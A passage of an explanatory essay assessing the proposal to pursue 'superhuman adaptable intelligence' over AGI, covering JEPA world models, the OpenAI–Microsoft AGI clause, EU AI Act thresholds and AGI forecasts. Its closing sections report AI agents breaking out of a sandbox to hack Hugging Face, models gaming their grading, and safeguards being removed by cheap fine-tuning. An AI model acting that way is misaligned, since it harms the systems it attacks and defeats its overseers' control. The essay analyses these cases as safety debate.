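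Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that Lean checked the result. Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that formal verification took another 17 hours after the search. The agents also looked for mistakes during the search. Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题* describes the process as a closed loop of construction, correction and verification.

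In July, Jarred Sumner described another long run in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. One engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude as it translated them into another language, Rust, in 11 days. A model that couldn't correct itself would have to make fewer than one mistake per 770,000 lines to have an even chance of making none in that many lines. The translation didn't require that accuracy, because a software translator can run the old and new programs on the same input and fix any differences, and large programs are useful even though they almost always contain some bugs.

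Defenders of LeCun's argument can reply that these successes depend on outside checking and many attempts. Lean checks the proofs and a compiler rejects faulty Rust code, and neither is a language model. A single model writing a long proof in one attempt, with nothing to correct it, might well have failed. This reply is sound, and it is consistent with the calculation of how errors accumulate when a model can recover from them.

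However, it is much weaker than the original claim. LeCun wrote on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)." Developers have made many changes since 2024, including to how they train models to reason and which tools they give them, but the models still produce one token at a time. People also rely on outside checks, such as referees in mathematics and tests in programming, and we don't conclude from this that human thought must diverge.

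### Work without a checker

Language models still do worse on work that software can't score. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

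These failures are evidence of weak judgment but may have little to do with accumulating errors. Scoring one argument is a short task, and a model can do it badly from the first sentence. To test LeCun's claim on such work, researchers would have to compare expert ratings of short and long versions of the same kind of task. The claim is most plausible where an early mistake goes unnoticed and shapes everything after it, as when a long business plan rests on a wrong guess about what customers want.

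Physical tasks differ because a robot can see the results of its actions. If it fails to grasp a cup, it can see that its hand is empty and try again. But it can't undo breaking the cup, and some mistakes injure people. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, a robot would get through 90 percent of 1,000-step tasks without one, but only 37 percent of 10,000-step tasks. LeCun's formula is correct for irreversible mistakes, whatever causes them, so it would also apply to a robot that used a world model, unless planning ahead made such mistakes rarer.

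## Why does the paper favor world models, and how have they done?

The main attraction of a world model is that it lets an AI predict the result of an action before taking it. For example, a robot that can predict that a tight grip will crack a cup can choose a looser one. Goldfeder and colleagues expect world models to help AI learn new tasks quickly.

### From fast learning to world models

The paper's case for world models starts with the claim that a system needs generic knowledge to specialize quickly in many different tasks. The paper offers little argument for this claim, but it is hard to dispute. Someone who knows that unsupported objects fall has less to learn about stacking boxes, and Toyota's robots needed fewer demonstrations of a new task after practicing many others.

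The step from generic knowledge to self-supervised learning has the best support. Most fields lack the large labeled datasets that supervised learning needs. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite image-recognition experiments in which self-supervised networks matched or beat supervised ones even when labels were plentiful. But the GPT models were also trained with self-supervised learning, so this step is no reason to prefer world models to language models.

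The paper's argument for world models is much less secure. It states only a belief that predicting abstract representations instead of tokens may improve performance, and that world models may help. The reason given is that a system with a world model can plan for unfamiliar tasks. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that a language model couldn't do the same. GPT-5.6 Sol in effect built world models when it wrote out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games as programs and planned with them.

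The paper also points out that the brain is a system of systems, and infers that no single system will adapt as people do. That doesn't follow, because a single network can have many specialized parts too. The paper calls the best architecture an open research question, so its preference for world models has to be justified by how well they work.

### How JEPA learns

LeCun's design for a world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent its input, and a JEPA predicts embeddings instead of pixels.

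In a video of a tree in the wind, a pixel at the edge of a leaf might be equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in the next frame. A network trained to minimize squared error would predict 0.5, a gray that never occurs. If it does this for every leaf, it predicts a blur, and it uses much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict and hardly anyone needs. Newer video generators avoid the blur by picking one plausible outcome, but they still have to draw every leaf. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that cutting videos into small squares and treating them like words doesn't work very well, because so many of the details in the next frame are not in the input.

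Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training, which works like this:

1. Software hides parts of a video clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible parts into embeddings.
3. A predictor takes these embeddings, along with the positions of the hidden parts, and predicts the embeddings of the hidden parts.
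4. A second encoder, a slowly changing copy of the first, processes the whole clip and produces the target embeddings.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

With *x* for the visible parts and *y* for the complete clip, the quantity to minimize is

loss = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

where *E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor and *Ē* the slowly changing copy. The bars with the subscript 1 mean that the differences are added up without regard to sign, counting only the hidden parts. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.3, 0.5), the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Pixels don't appear in the formula, so the encoder is free to record that there is a tree and leave out what each leaf is doing.

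### The danger of collapse

The same freedom allows the encoder to give the same output for every video, such as a row of zeros. The predictor could then always predict zeros, and the loss would be zero even though the system had learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and he considers preventing it the main difficulty with JEPA.

V-JEPA 2 relies on its second encoder to avoid collapse. Training never adjusts this encoder directly. Its settings are a running average of the first encoder's, so the targets change only slowly and the two encoders can't quickly converge on a constant output. This makes collapse unlikely in practice but doesn't rule it out, because a constant output would still have a loss of zero.

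A newer method penalizes collapse directly. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses a penalty called SIGReg, which grows as the spread of embeddings across different inputs departs from a bell curve in any direction. A model that produced a row of zeros for every input would get a large penalty.

But an encoder can produce varied embeddings and still leave out what matters for planning. Zhang and colleagues found this when they trained on DROID, a public collection of robot videos from many rooms. The background of a clip hardly changes between frames, so it is easier to predict than the robot's movements. The encoder learned to represent the room and discarded the robot, and the resulting plans were no better than leaving the arm still. The team fixed this by also training the model to infer the robot's action from two consecutive embeddings, which it can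 do only if the embeddings contain information about the robot.

This failure is a problem for the idea that a system should keep what it can predict and drop the rest, because the system may keep useless information and drop what the task depends on.

### Planning toward a picture

V-JEPA 2 learned about the world from video, but not how its own actions would affect it. To teach it this, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder, which removed the risk of collapse at this stage, and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of DROID video. The predictor takes the current embedding and a proposed movement of the robot's arm, and predicts the next embedding. Feeding its predictions back in lets it predict the results of several movements in a row.

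To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the result, such as a cup in the robot's gripper. The encoder turns the picture into a goal embedding, and the software searches for the movements whose predicted outcome is closest to it:

best actions = the sequence that minimizes ‖predicted embedding − goal embedding‖₁

There are too many sequences to try them all, so the software starts with random guesses and improves them. Suppose the gripper should move 3 centimeters to the right and the first four guesses are −1, 1, 2 and 4 centimeters. These miss by 4, 2, 1 and 1 centimeters, so the software keeps the best two, 2 and 4, and draws its next guesses around their average, 3. After a few rounds, the robot makes the first movement of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again, so a wrong prediction won't necessarily ruin the attempt.

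Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video. In three reaching tests, the arm came within 4 centimeters of its target. The system could also grasp objects and move them, though for these tasks the team gave it three pictures (the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final result) and told it how many steps to take toward each.

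Searching among embeddings is also faster than generating video. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, the system takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, while a similar system that plans by generating images takes about 4 minutes.

By the standard of SAI, the striking result is that the robot needed no demonstrations of a new task. But the training video already showed people using the same type of arm to handle objects, so the robot was applying familiar skills in a new place, which is easier than learning a new skill. Someone also had to make the goal pictures, and a picture can't express every goal, such as making soup less salty.

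### Dreamer 4 and Genie

Goldfeder and colleagues write that "pixels are not state" and recommend moving to systems that predict abstract representations. They give Dreamer 4, Genie 2 and JEPA as examples, but these three differ in how much their representations can leave out.

| System | What it predicts | What the representation must keep | How the system chooses actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
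| JEPA | Embeddings | Enough for prediction, plus whatever the protection against collapse requires | It searches for actions that lead to a goal |
| Dreamer 4 | Compressed video frames | Enough to rebuild the picture | A policy learns by practicing inside the model |
| Genie 2 | Compressed video frames, which it turns into pictures | Enough to rebuild the picture | A person or a separate agent chooses them |

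Dreamer 4 and Genie make their predictions in a compressed space, so the grouping is defensible. But Genie is meant to generate worlds that people can see and explore, and Assran and colleagues class the original Genie as video generation, the approach they argue against. Of the three, only JEPA follows LeCun's advice to discard whatever cannot be predicted.

Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system, learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). First, a network learned to compress the video frames and rebuild them. A world model then learned to predict the compressed frames that would follow each mouse movement or key press. Finally, a policy learned by trial and error inside the world model, without interacting with the real game during training.

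The test was to find diamonds, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found them in only about seven of 1,000 one-hour games (0.7 percent), but no earlier agent trained on recordings alone had found any. It made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29 percent of games. A policy that the team built from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made one in 11 percent.

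Dreamer 4's results support world models but weaken LeCun's objection to pixels, because its representation has to preserve enough to rebuild the picture. A person who tried 16 tasks inside its simulation of Minecraft, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model that the team tested. Minecraft's blocky world is much easier to draw than a forest, though, so the objection may still hold for real video. Hafner and colleagues say that Genie 3, which trained on far more varied scenes, still struggles with the precise physics of objects.

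They are also good evidence for the step from generic knowledge to self-supervised learning. Video is plentiful, but little of it comes with a record of which keys the player pressed. When the team kept those records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model learned mostly from video alone and still got between 85 and 100 percent of the benefit of having records for every hour, depending on the measure.

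Dreamer 4 needs more preparation for a new task than a JEPA does. Its team labeled 20 tasks in the recordings so that the system could learn to recognize success, and then had to train the policy through practice. A JEPA needs only a picture of the new goal, but it has to search before every move, while a trained policy acts immediately.

### Larger models and longer plans

Two papers from October 2026 extended JEPA. In *RoboJEPA*, a Meta project, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept a V-JEPA encoder frozen and trained predictors of many sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They wanted to know whether more computation would reliably improve predictions, as it does for language models.

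It did. The error followed the curve

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*)

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *E* is the error that remains however much is used, and the team estimated *A*, *α* and *γ* from the data. A curve fitted only to the smaller models closely predicted the errors of the two largest. However, the largest models were already close to *E*, so with the same data and training method, more computation would have helped little.

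The team then gave a real robot arm a single picture of the finished task. For context, they also tested two policies that follow written instructions:

| System | Grasp an object | Lift it | Pick it up and place it elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboJEPA, largest version | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

None of the systems had extra training on these tasks. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the results directly, because pictures and instructions set goals differently and the two policies had further training on DROID. DROID consists mostly of picking things up and placing them, and rarely uses words such as "lift," which may be why the policies did so badly at what looks like the easier task. RoboJEPA's results follow the difficulty of the tasks more closely, but it still failed almost three times out of four at the most useful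 one. It also took several seconds on multiple processors to plan several movements.

Planning far ahead is difficult for a JEPA because it makes each new prediction from its earlier ones, just as a language model continues its own text. Zhang and colleagues write that over many small steps "prediction error compounds," the same criticism that Goldfeder and colleagues make of language models. The problem has partial remedies in world models too. Zholus and colleagues first trained their models on only two steps of their own predictions, and small models often beat large ones on a simulated task of reaching around an obstacle. After the team extended this to ten steps late in training, performance improved steadily with more computation.

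Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of steps instead. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below it. With three levels, the top one covers 40 of the lowest level's steps in 10 predictions. The top level makes a rough plan, and the lower levels work out how to reach each stage. When a four-legged robot had to cross a simulated maze, planning with one level succeeded in 18 percent of attempts, two levels in 39 percent, three in 73 percent and four in 63 percent.

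The top level kept track of the robot's position in the maze but lost the exact pose of its legs. LeCun had told Manyika that higher levels would have to drop detail to predict further ahead. But the higher levels discarded little in simulated tasks with blocks and cubes, where everything moved at similar speeds. On one of these tasks, pushing a T-shaped block, adding a third level made the results worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it well.

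H-JEPA is some way from the fast learner that SAI describes. The team trained a separate model for each simulated environment and has not yet tried the method on a physical robot. On the DROID videos, the team measured only how closely the robot arm's planned path followed the path a human operator chose.

### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs, founded in December 2025, announced in March 2026 that it had raised a seed round of $1.03 billion from investors including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung. It plans to work with manufacturing, biomedical and robotics companies. Its first partner is Nabla, which has the same chief executive and makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients.

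The company has published research, including H-JEPA, produced with New York University and other institutions. But it has not shown a product and did not expect to have one to sell for about five years. Michael Rabbat, its vice president for world models, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

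A year is a short time to build a new kind of AI, so the lack of a product is only weak evidence that the approach won't work. It does mean the best evidence for JEPA on real robots comes from Meta, the company LeCun left. Rabbat also worked on V-JEPA 2 there.

### Does uniform research slow progress?

Goldfeder and colleagues also want alternatives to language models because "homogeneity kills research." Shared tools and benchmarks make it easy for everyone to improve the same kind of model. The field may then get stuck with a design that is better than similar designs but worse than one nobody has tried. LeCun has put the advice to researchers more bluntly, telling them "Don't Work on LLMs," according to Language Log.

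There is some historical support for this. In the early 2000s, a method called the support vector machine did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers switched to it. A few, including LeCun, kept working on neural networks, which overtook other methods once there was enough data and computing power. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, use this example to argue that a field should protect ideas that currently score badly. They cite evidence that AI research has concentrated on fewer themes in recent years, and a mathematical model in which scientists who share less with one another agree more slowly but are more likely to agree on the right answer.

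Lotfi and colleagues also present an opposing argument from the statistician David Donoho, that progress speeds up when researchers share data and code and compete on the same challenges, because anyone can check a result and build on it the next day. They accept that this is "real and valuable," and that a field organized around benchmarks produced AlphaFold and GPT-4. They reply that benchmarks are good at picking out the best existing ideas, but that someone first had to develop those ideas without much encouragement.

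JEPA itself has benefited from shared methods. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are both transformers, the type of network that made modern language models possible, and Zholus and colleagues took the idea of a scaling curve from research on language models. The transformer also shows the value of variety, since its central attention mechanism came from work on machine translation, and AlphaFold 2 later used a version adapted to proteins. Progress seems to need both separate groups working on their own problems and a quick way to share what they find.

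It is less clear that SAI would make research more varied. Goldfeder and colleagues also hold that precise measurement is one of the strongest causes of progress, and they want to judge systems by how fast they learn. If everyone adopted that measure, researchers would crowd around whatever scored best on it, and language models already score best on ARC-AGI-3. Diversity is a good reason to fund world models while most of the field works on something else, but it is an equally good reason to fund any other neglected approach.

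### LeCun on language models in 2026

At a conference in Paris in July, LeCun still said that language models are useful but will not get us to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. That may be true, but children blind from birth also come to understand the physical world very well, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

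According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, Yann LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He added that before robots can perform actions they were never trained for, they will need an entirely new kind of system that predicts what comes next as people do.

This is a large exception, since the Navier–Stokes proof had appeared a month earlier and was plainly more than a replay of what mathematicians already knew. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun offers an explanation for why these two fields are different. He says a "pure LLM" does no search, but some newer systems produce many candidate answers and select the best, and programs can be run and proofs can be checked. He no longer regards such systems as pure LLMs. This makes his position consistent, but it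 also means his criticism of pure LLMs applies less and less to the systems people use.

The word "replays" still seems too strong outside mathematics and software. The cell model C2S-Scale, for example, correctly predicted a drug effect that was new to biologists. His assessment fits robotics much better, as GPT-6 Astra's trouble with simulated hands suggests.

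## What would change if the goal of AI were SAI instead of AGI?

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a public debate about SAI instead of AGI to bring "better communication, clearer goals, and more rapid progress." Companies, lawmakers and forecasters already rely on AGI or similar terms, so we can ask whether SAI would serve them better.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft depended partly on when AGI arrived. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies." Willison (2026) traces how the wording changed after that in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents that The Information described in 2024, the companies had agreed that they would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors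 the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. This threshold is measurable but has little to do with intelligence, since a very good advertising system might meet it and a brilliant AI scientist that nobody would pay for would not.

Microsoft (2025) announced a different procedure in October of that year, under which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it. Six months later the companies amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) described the new terms without mentioning AGI at all:

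| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not in the announcement |

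The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," so Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. The full contract is not public, so AGI might still matter somewhere in it. In late July, Malik (2026) reported the loss of exclusivity in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, but the article seems to describe the April terms rather than a further change.

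Under the October terms, OpenAI would have gained from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. They would have had the same conflict over SAI, because its definition leaves out who chooses the tasks and how fast the system must learn them. A contract could fill these gaps, for example by requiring a system to learn each of 50 randomly chosen occupations to a professional standard within 100 hours, but it could define AGI in just as much detail. The companies solved the problem more simply by using a date.

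### "Significant generality" in European law

The European Union's AI Act doesn't use the term AGI, but it has special rules for "general-purpose AI models," which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies that put such models on the European market must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risks, they have further duties, such as evaluating the model's safety and reporting incidents. The Act presumes a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

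The European Commission has no direct measure of generality. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a list of required tasks as infeasible and offer a rule of thumb instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each adjustable number in the model, so a model with a billion such numbers would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

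The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech meets the rule of thumb, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Chess and weather models don't count either. A smaller model can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

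European lawmakers thus use "general" to mean "broad," and the paper's argument that people are not truly general makes no difference to them. Its criticism of measurement is more relevant, since the Commission itself calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality. But a developer can estimate computation without testing the model.

The distinction between doing and learning could expose a gap in the law. The Act classifies models by the tasks they can perform, so a very fast learner that had mastered only a few tasks might not count as general-purpose, although it could soon do many more. LeCun's JEPA models would also fail the rule of thumb, however much computation went into them, because they produce embeddings, not text or pictures. The Commission could still treat such a model as an exception to that rule. A legal test that took account of what a model can quickly learn would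 cover it more reliably, and this is probably the best practical use for the idea behind SAI. Somebody would have to design that test, though, and companies would want to know the result before they spent heavily on training.

Companies that followed the paper's advice and sold separate specialist systems might escape the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Other parts of the Act could still apply to them, because those parts cover particular uses of AI, such as in medical devices.

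### Two forecasts of AGI

In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. On 25 November his colleague Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50 percent and provisionally estimated it at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Hassabis and Legg define AGI differently. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Hassabis saying that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all," including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do the cognitive things that people can typically do, which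 don't include deriving general relativity. A machine could therefore prove Legg's forecast right in 2027 without meeting Hassabis's definition.

Goldfeder and colleagues complain about this sort of confusion, but the word "minimal" already clears up much of it. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why Hassabis's forecast has changed. He was using the same demanding definition at Davos in January, when he gave a range of five to ten years, so he seems to have changed his mind about the pace of progress.

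Hassabis's relativity test would be hard to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, and developers would have to remove every later edit and footnote from it. The text could also include one of the theory's central ideas, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which Einstein published in 1907. If the system succeeded, it would demonstrate extraordinary scientific creativity, but the test wouldn't show whether the system could also write a good novel.

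Unclear definitions also make forecasts hard to score. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Legg's 65 percent forecast would score 0.12 if minimal AGI arrived in time (0.35²) and 0.42 if it didn't (0.65²). If judges couldn't agree on whether a model qualified as minimal AGI, they couldn't choose between the two scores.

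A forecast of SAI would be even harder to check than either of these, because judges would have to test physical tasks and useful tasks beyond human ability, with no agreed deadline for learning them. Forecasts about learning speed on a named test are much easier to check, and they don't require the term SAI. For example, someone who predicted in March 2026 that a model would need fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3 could have checked the answer in September.

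### Why narrow systems might be safer

The paper mentions people who fear that AI will subordinate humanity but hardly discusses whether SAI would be safe. Others have argued that specialization makes AI easier to control.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this argument at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Many discussions of AI risk assumed a single agent pursuing its goals across the whole world. Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a defined job with limited time and resources. If a city wanted a bridge, one service might propose designs, another check their strength and a third estimate the cost, while people made the final choice. The service that checks strength doesn't need plans for the city's future and has no reason to resist being switched off. Together, the services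 could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services.

Drexler also complained that common definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing a job well. AI developers can separate the two by training a system in the laboratory, stopping the training, testing the result and releasing only the tested system.

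Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a similar proposal in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on 6 November 2025. Nine days earlier, a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. Suleyman wants extremely capable AI that stays in the service of people, works within limits and mostly concentrates on particular fields. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases. Practicing doctors, who had to work without books or colleagues, solved about 20 percent.

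That diagnostic system shows that a specialist can be less limited than it looks. Its software coordinates general language models, which act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and order tests. The system focuses on medicine because of this software and its instructions, and without them the same models could write code or plan a holiday. AlphaFold is more firmly limited because it was trained only to predict molecular structures.

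Even a truly narrow system can be dangerous if its one skill can be used to cause harm. In 2022 researchers at a small drug company reported changing a model for designing medicines to favor toxic molecules instead of penalizing them. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that the researchers predicted would be highly poisonous, including some known nerve agents. Such a danger is easier to foresee in a narrow system, since it is fairly obvious how a model that designs molecules could be misused.

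Commercial pressure also works against Drexler's arrangement. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act on their own will tend to outcompete those that only advise, partly because they can choose what to try next and learn from it. A company that needs a person to approve each step may lose to one that doesn't. Drexler's argument shows that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without a general agent, but they may still build one.

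### Skills acquired after testing

SAI has to be able to learn any human task, so it is not limited in the way Drexler's services are. Those tasks include harmful ones, such as fraud and breaking into computer networks.

Safety testers usually examine a particular version of a model. Suppose they find that it can't break into a well-defended network. That result will remain useful for some time if the model would need another year of training to learn how, but it may be out of date the same day if the model could learn in an afternoon. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to shorten learning time as much as possible, which would also shorten the time for which such tests can be trusted.

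Today's models can already change a lot after testing. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, by training it further on only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The software used with a model can also change what it can do, without further training. Anyone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without Zeng and colleagues' software would have badly underestimated it.

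European rules leave room for such changes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25, the same amount above which the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risks. The Commission set the limit high so that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't require heavy paperwork. But a model that learns quickly needs little computation for each new skill, so customers could teach it many skills before they reached the limit. The original developer would keep its own duties.

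Testers could respond by measuring how quickly a model learns dangerous skills, as well as whether it already has them. OpenAI did something like this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had not classed as highly dangerous in either field. The metric for SAI would be useful here, though slower learning would be the safer result.

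Another option is to follow Drexler and separate learning from use. An SAI could stay in a secure laboratory and produce specialists, which testers would examine and which would stop learning once in service. A hospital would get a fixed diagnostic system and a factory would get a fixed robot controller. This would suit the paper's preference for specialists and make each product about as easy to test as any other fixed model. However, the laboratory would still contain a system able to learn almost anything, and its owners would have to control it. This option would also give up some of the benefit of adaptability, since the factory's robot couldn't learn from its mistakes.

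### LeCun on the risk, and those who disagree

LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Nor does he say he is worried about recent incidents in which AI agents got out of control, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He calls the incidents "totally preventable" and says the agents did what their developers had asked. He blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to keep agents away from other computers.

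Better sandboxes might well have prevented the hack, but a leak in a sandbox matters only if the system inside can exploit it. AlphaFold could have run in the same sandbox for years without attacking anyone. The incident is therefore a better safety argument for specialization than any in the paper. It also shows a problem with that argument, because companies want agents that are good at programming, and an agent that understands software well can often find its security holes too.

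박 reported that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. However, aviation regulators certify a fixed design and must approve major changes to it, and a system that keeps learning in use has no such design.

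LeCun also said that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and take over. This has been roughly true so far, but is less likely to stay true if his proposal succeeds, because a system that could learn any profession within days would make progress in many fields at once, and much faster.

He does have a technical answer to the problem of control. In the Harvard lecture from which the paper took its argument about errors, he proposed that an AI should plan its actions with a world model and choose the plan with the lowest total cost:

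total cost = distance from the goal + penalties for breaking safety rules

Engineers might give a kitchen robot a penalty for any plan that brings a knife near a person, large enough that the robot would always choose a slower route around them. This seems more dependable than training a language model to give safe answers, since that training may not hold in every situation. But the penalty works only if the world model predicts that the knife will come near someone. An early version of H-JEPA ignored the robot's own arm, and no penalty could have made up for that. Engineers would also have to define "harm" in a way a computer can calculate, which is much easier for knives than for fraud.

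Forlini notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are deeply concerned about the risks. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* reports that Hinton told a Toronto audience in November that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control. At the same event Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

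LeCun's remark that the hacking agents did what they were asked doesn't address this worry. A model that games its grading also does what its training rewarded, but its developers wanted something else. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push," meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. Such an agenda might explain why some of them chose the subject, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

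This dispute is a difficult case for the paper's claim that disagreement about AI comes more from terminology than from evidence. LeCun and Hinton disagree about how a capable AI system will behave and whether engineers can control it, and dropping the term AGI would not require either of them to change his mind.

### The reception of SAI

The most detailed published response is *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a Machine Learning Times column by Eric Siegel, a consultant and former Columbia professor. Siegel suspects the name is a fund-raising buzzword but considers the paper "a net positive" because it gives the industry a more realistic goal. He has a professional interest in the subject, since he runs a company that helps businesses deploy machine learning for specific purposes.

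Siegel understands SAI as a return to "specialized, narrow AI" and a step away from autonomous, human-level agents. The paper's advice about proteins and laundry encourages that reading. But a system that can learn any human task is not narrow, and LeCun expects machines to match people in every domain. Siegel likes the paper and had discussed it on his podcast. If even he takes SAI to mean something much more modest than its definition, politicians and investors will probably do the same, and the new term would confuse people much as AGI did.

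*The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future*, a shorter response published on the blog New Savanna in June 2026, agrees that many specialized AIs will appear, whatever happens with AGI, and suggests thinking of them as "intelligent instruments." It also notes that nobody calls trains, planes and cars "superhuman vehicular transportation." We learn more about a car from its speed and fuel consumption than from the fact that it is faster than any runner.

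Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects more broadly to the field's vocabulary. In an interview reported in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he says the term "artificial intelligence" was bound to cause hysteria. When AI was no longer enough, he says, people started talking about AGI, and now they talk about superintelligence, which he considers a term from science fiction. He was not discussing SAI, but he would probably also dislike a term that begins with "superhuman".

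Dropping AGI has had more support than adopting SAI, even at AMI Labs, LeCun's own company. In July its chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, said that he opposed using the term AGI in discussions of the industry and that the company doesn't chase labels. 蕃新聞's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026), which relays the story from The Tech Buzz, lists "specialized AI systems" and "world models" as clearer alternatives but doesn't mention SAI. It also suggests that Lebrun's position may help present AMI Labs as putting science first.

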